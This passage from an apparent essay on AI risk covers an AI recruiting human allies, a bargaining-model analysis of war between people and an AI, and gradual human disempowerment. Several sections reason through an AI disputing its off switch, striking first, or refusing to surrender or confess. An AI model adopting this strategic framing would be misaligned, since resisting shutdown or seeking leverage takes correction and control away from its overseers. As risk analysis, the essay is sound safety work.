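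An ally can gain from helping an AI even when the world as a whole loses. Suppose a country would earn $100 billion by sheltering an AI that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $1 trillion. If the country would bear 3 percent of this, its expected loss is $30 billion, so on average it comes out $70 billion ahead while the world as a whole loses $900 billion. A government could make this choice without being wicked or stupid. Other countries could change its mind by threatening sanctions that would cost it more than $70 billion, if they found out in time.

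Colonial conquests show how much local allies can do for a small invading force. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred soldiers. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of fighters from Tlaxcala and other places. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades, and the Spaniards looked like useful partners. They did not see themselves as siding with Europeans against Americans. Tlaxcala received privileges for its help, but Spain then ruled its people too, for three centuries.

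An AI would not need to be stronger than humanity if it could get one part of humanity to fight another. Its human allies might think they were using the AI, as the Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés.

The comparison is weak in other ways. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and more Spanish ships kept arriving. The Spaniards could live off the land, while an AI in an ally's data centre would constantly need that ally's electricity. Cortés is also famous because he won. Many expeditions failed, and the Tlaxcalans might have destroyed his army when they fought him, before they became his allies. People today also know the history of such alliances, though that knowledge has rarely stopped governments from making risky alliances.

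### Why both sides might prefer a deal

Even enemies with opposite goals usually avoid war, because fighting destroys things they both want. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. Goldstein applies it to AI of roughly human-level power.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. Each side can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 units from a war. If they agree that the AI gets 45 and people get 55, both do better than they would by fighting. The same is true of any division that gives the AI between 40 and 60 units.

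More generally, if the AI's chance of winning is p, it will accept any deal that gives it more than 100p − 10 units, and people will accept any deal that gives the AI less than 100p + 10.

| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI would accept | Most people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 70 | 90 |
| 95% | 85 | 100 |

A peaceful deal can still be a bad one for people. In the last row, people would rather give up everything than fight, because they expect to lose more in the war than they could win. The range of deals both sides would accept also depends on how much damage war would do to each. If it did 10 units of damage to people but only 1 to the AI, that range would be 11 units wide instead of 20. An AI that could win with little damage to itself would therefore have little reason to negotiate.

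### How the deal can fall apart

The calculation assumes the two sides agree about who is likely to win. If each instead thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 60 units from war and demands at least that much, but there are only 100 units to share. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of the AI's chance differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI. People have never fought such a war, and a score on a test of AI ability can't be converted into a chance of victory. Even specialists may know little about what an AI can do. METR, for example, failed to get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. If officials see AI as a tool that can't rebel, they may put their own chance of winning at 100 percent and not consider negotiating.

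An AI might be unable to correct the mistake. It could claim to know a way into the army's computers, but people might think it was bluffing. If it proved its claim by showing them the weakness, they would repair it and the AI would lose its advantage. Armies have the same problem with secret weapons, but they can show some of their strength through parades and missile tests.

Rapid progress makes this worse because estimates go out of date. If an ability doubles every four months, a measurement made six months ago is too low by a factor of almost three.

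The other danger is that one side may be unable to trust the other's promises. Suppose there are 100 units to divide every year for ten years, and whoever wins a war takes all of them. People have a 50 percent chance of winning today, so they can expect 490 units from fighting now, which is half of 1,000 minus 10 lost in the fighting. The AI offers an equal split, which would give people 500. Both sides would prefer this to war.

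But suppose that a year later the AI's chance of winning has risen to 95 percent. There are 900 units left, and people could now expect only 35 from a war (5 percent of 900, minus 10). The AI could break the agreement and offer them little more than that. Even if people had taken all 100 units in the first year and then bargained as well as they could, they would get about 155 in total. If they expect this, they will attack while they still have an even chance. The AI may anticipate that attack and strike first.

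Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful. He adds that slow changes in power are less dangerous than sudden ones, because the weaker side can ask for slightly better terms as power shifts. Nobody can make these gradual adjustments if an AI becomes much more capable overnight.

Some disputes leave almost no room for compromise. If people and an AI disagreed over its off switch, whoever won would also be stronger in every later dispute. An AI that accepted a working off switch could not enforce any other promise people had made to it. Goldstein sees the same problem in an AI's right to improve itself, since even limited improvement would shift the balance of power.

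People would also struggle to convince an AI that they would keep their word. OpenAI says that after the July attack it deactivated and encrypted the model most involved. One reader who discussed the investigation worried that this would teach future AI systems not to get caught. OpenAI had good reasons to lock away a dangerous model, but an AI that expected the same treatment would have little reason to confess or surrender.

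If war did break out, it might be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight with restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human enemies base this expectation on precedents and on things they both have to lose, such as civilians, but both might be missing in a war with an AI.

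Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they could gain from peaceful trade. Limits on growth seem the most promising because they would help people judge an AI's strength and trust an agreement with it, but rival companies and countries would have to observe them. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. This might help keep a war limited, but it would give the AI side the safe headquarters that Karnofsky thinks it would need to win.

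All this applies poorly to the AI systems of 2026. The 1,200 agents on the message board had no government and no lasting aims, and their runs soon ended, so nobody could have negotiated with them.

### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control to AI systems that never rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even gradual progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until the result was an existential catastrophe. Governments and companies take account of people's wishes partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, they could ignore those wishes more easily. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less to fear from a strike.

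The bargaining model helps explain why people might not resist. Suppose people would lose 10 units by fighting, and each year they lose 5 to systems they don't control. Fighting over any single year's loss wouldn't be worth it, but after ten years they would have lost 50. People who looked ahead would act sooner, but voters and companies often don't look ahead, and each loss might come with cheaper goods or better medicine.

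People may not hand over the most important decisions to AI. Barak and Edelman think company boards would be unlikely to trust an AI boss blindly, since boards already struggle to agree on whether a human boss is doing well. They expect AI to do the work of engineers and scientists while people remain in charge.

But a human boss can be in charge in name only. A manager who spends five minutes checking each AI decision can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If the company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, she sees fewer than one in 100. She can still set the goals and choose which decisions to check, so she has some control. She would have less if she kept losing customers to competitors who checked nothing.

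*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar accounts, points out that these accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for difficult work, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. The decline in human influence might then stop well short of catastrophe.

Another objection is that obedient AI could strengthen ordinary people. Each voter might have an AI adviser that read new laws and warned her when she was about to lose something important. This would make it harder for people to lose control without noticing. It would help less if a voter knew what was happening but her government no longer needed her work or taxes.

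People would at least have years to change course, and no enemy would be trying to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still avoid the danger through regulation, international agreements and ways of strengthening human influence. International agreements matter because if only one country took decisions back from AI, it might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, and its citizens might vote to hand those decisions to AI again.
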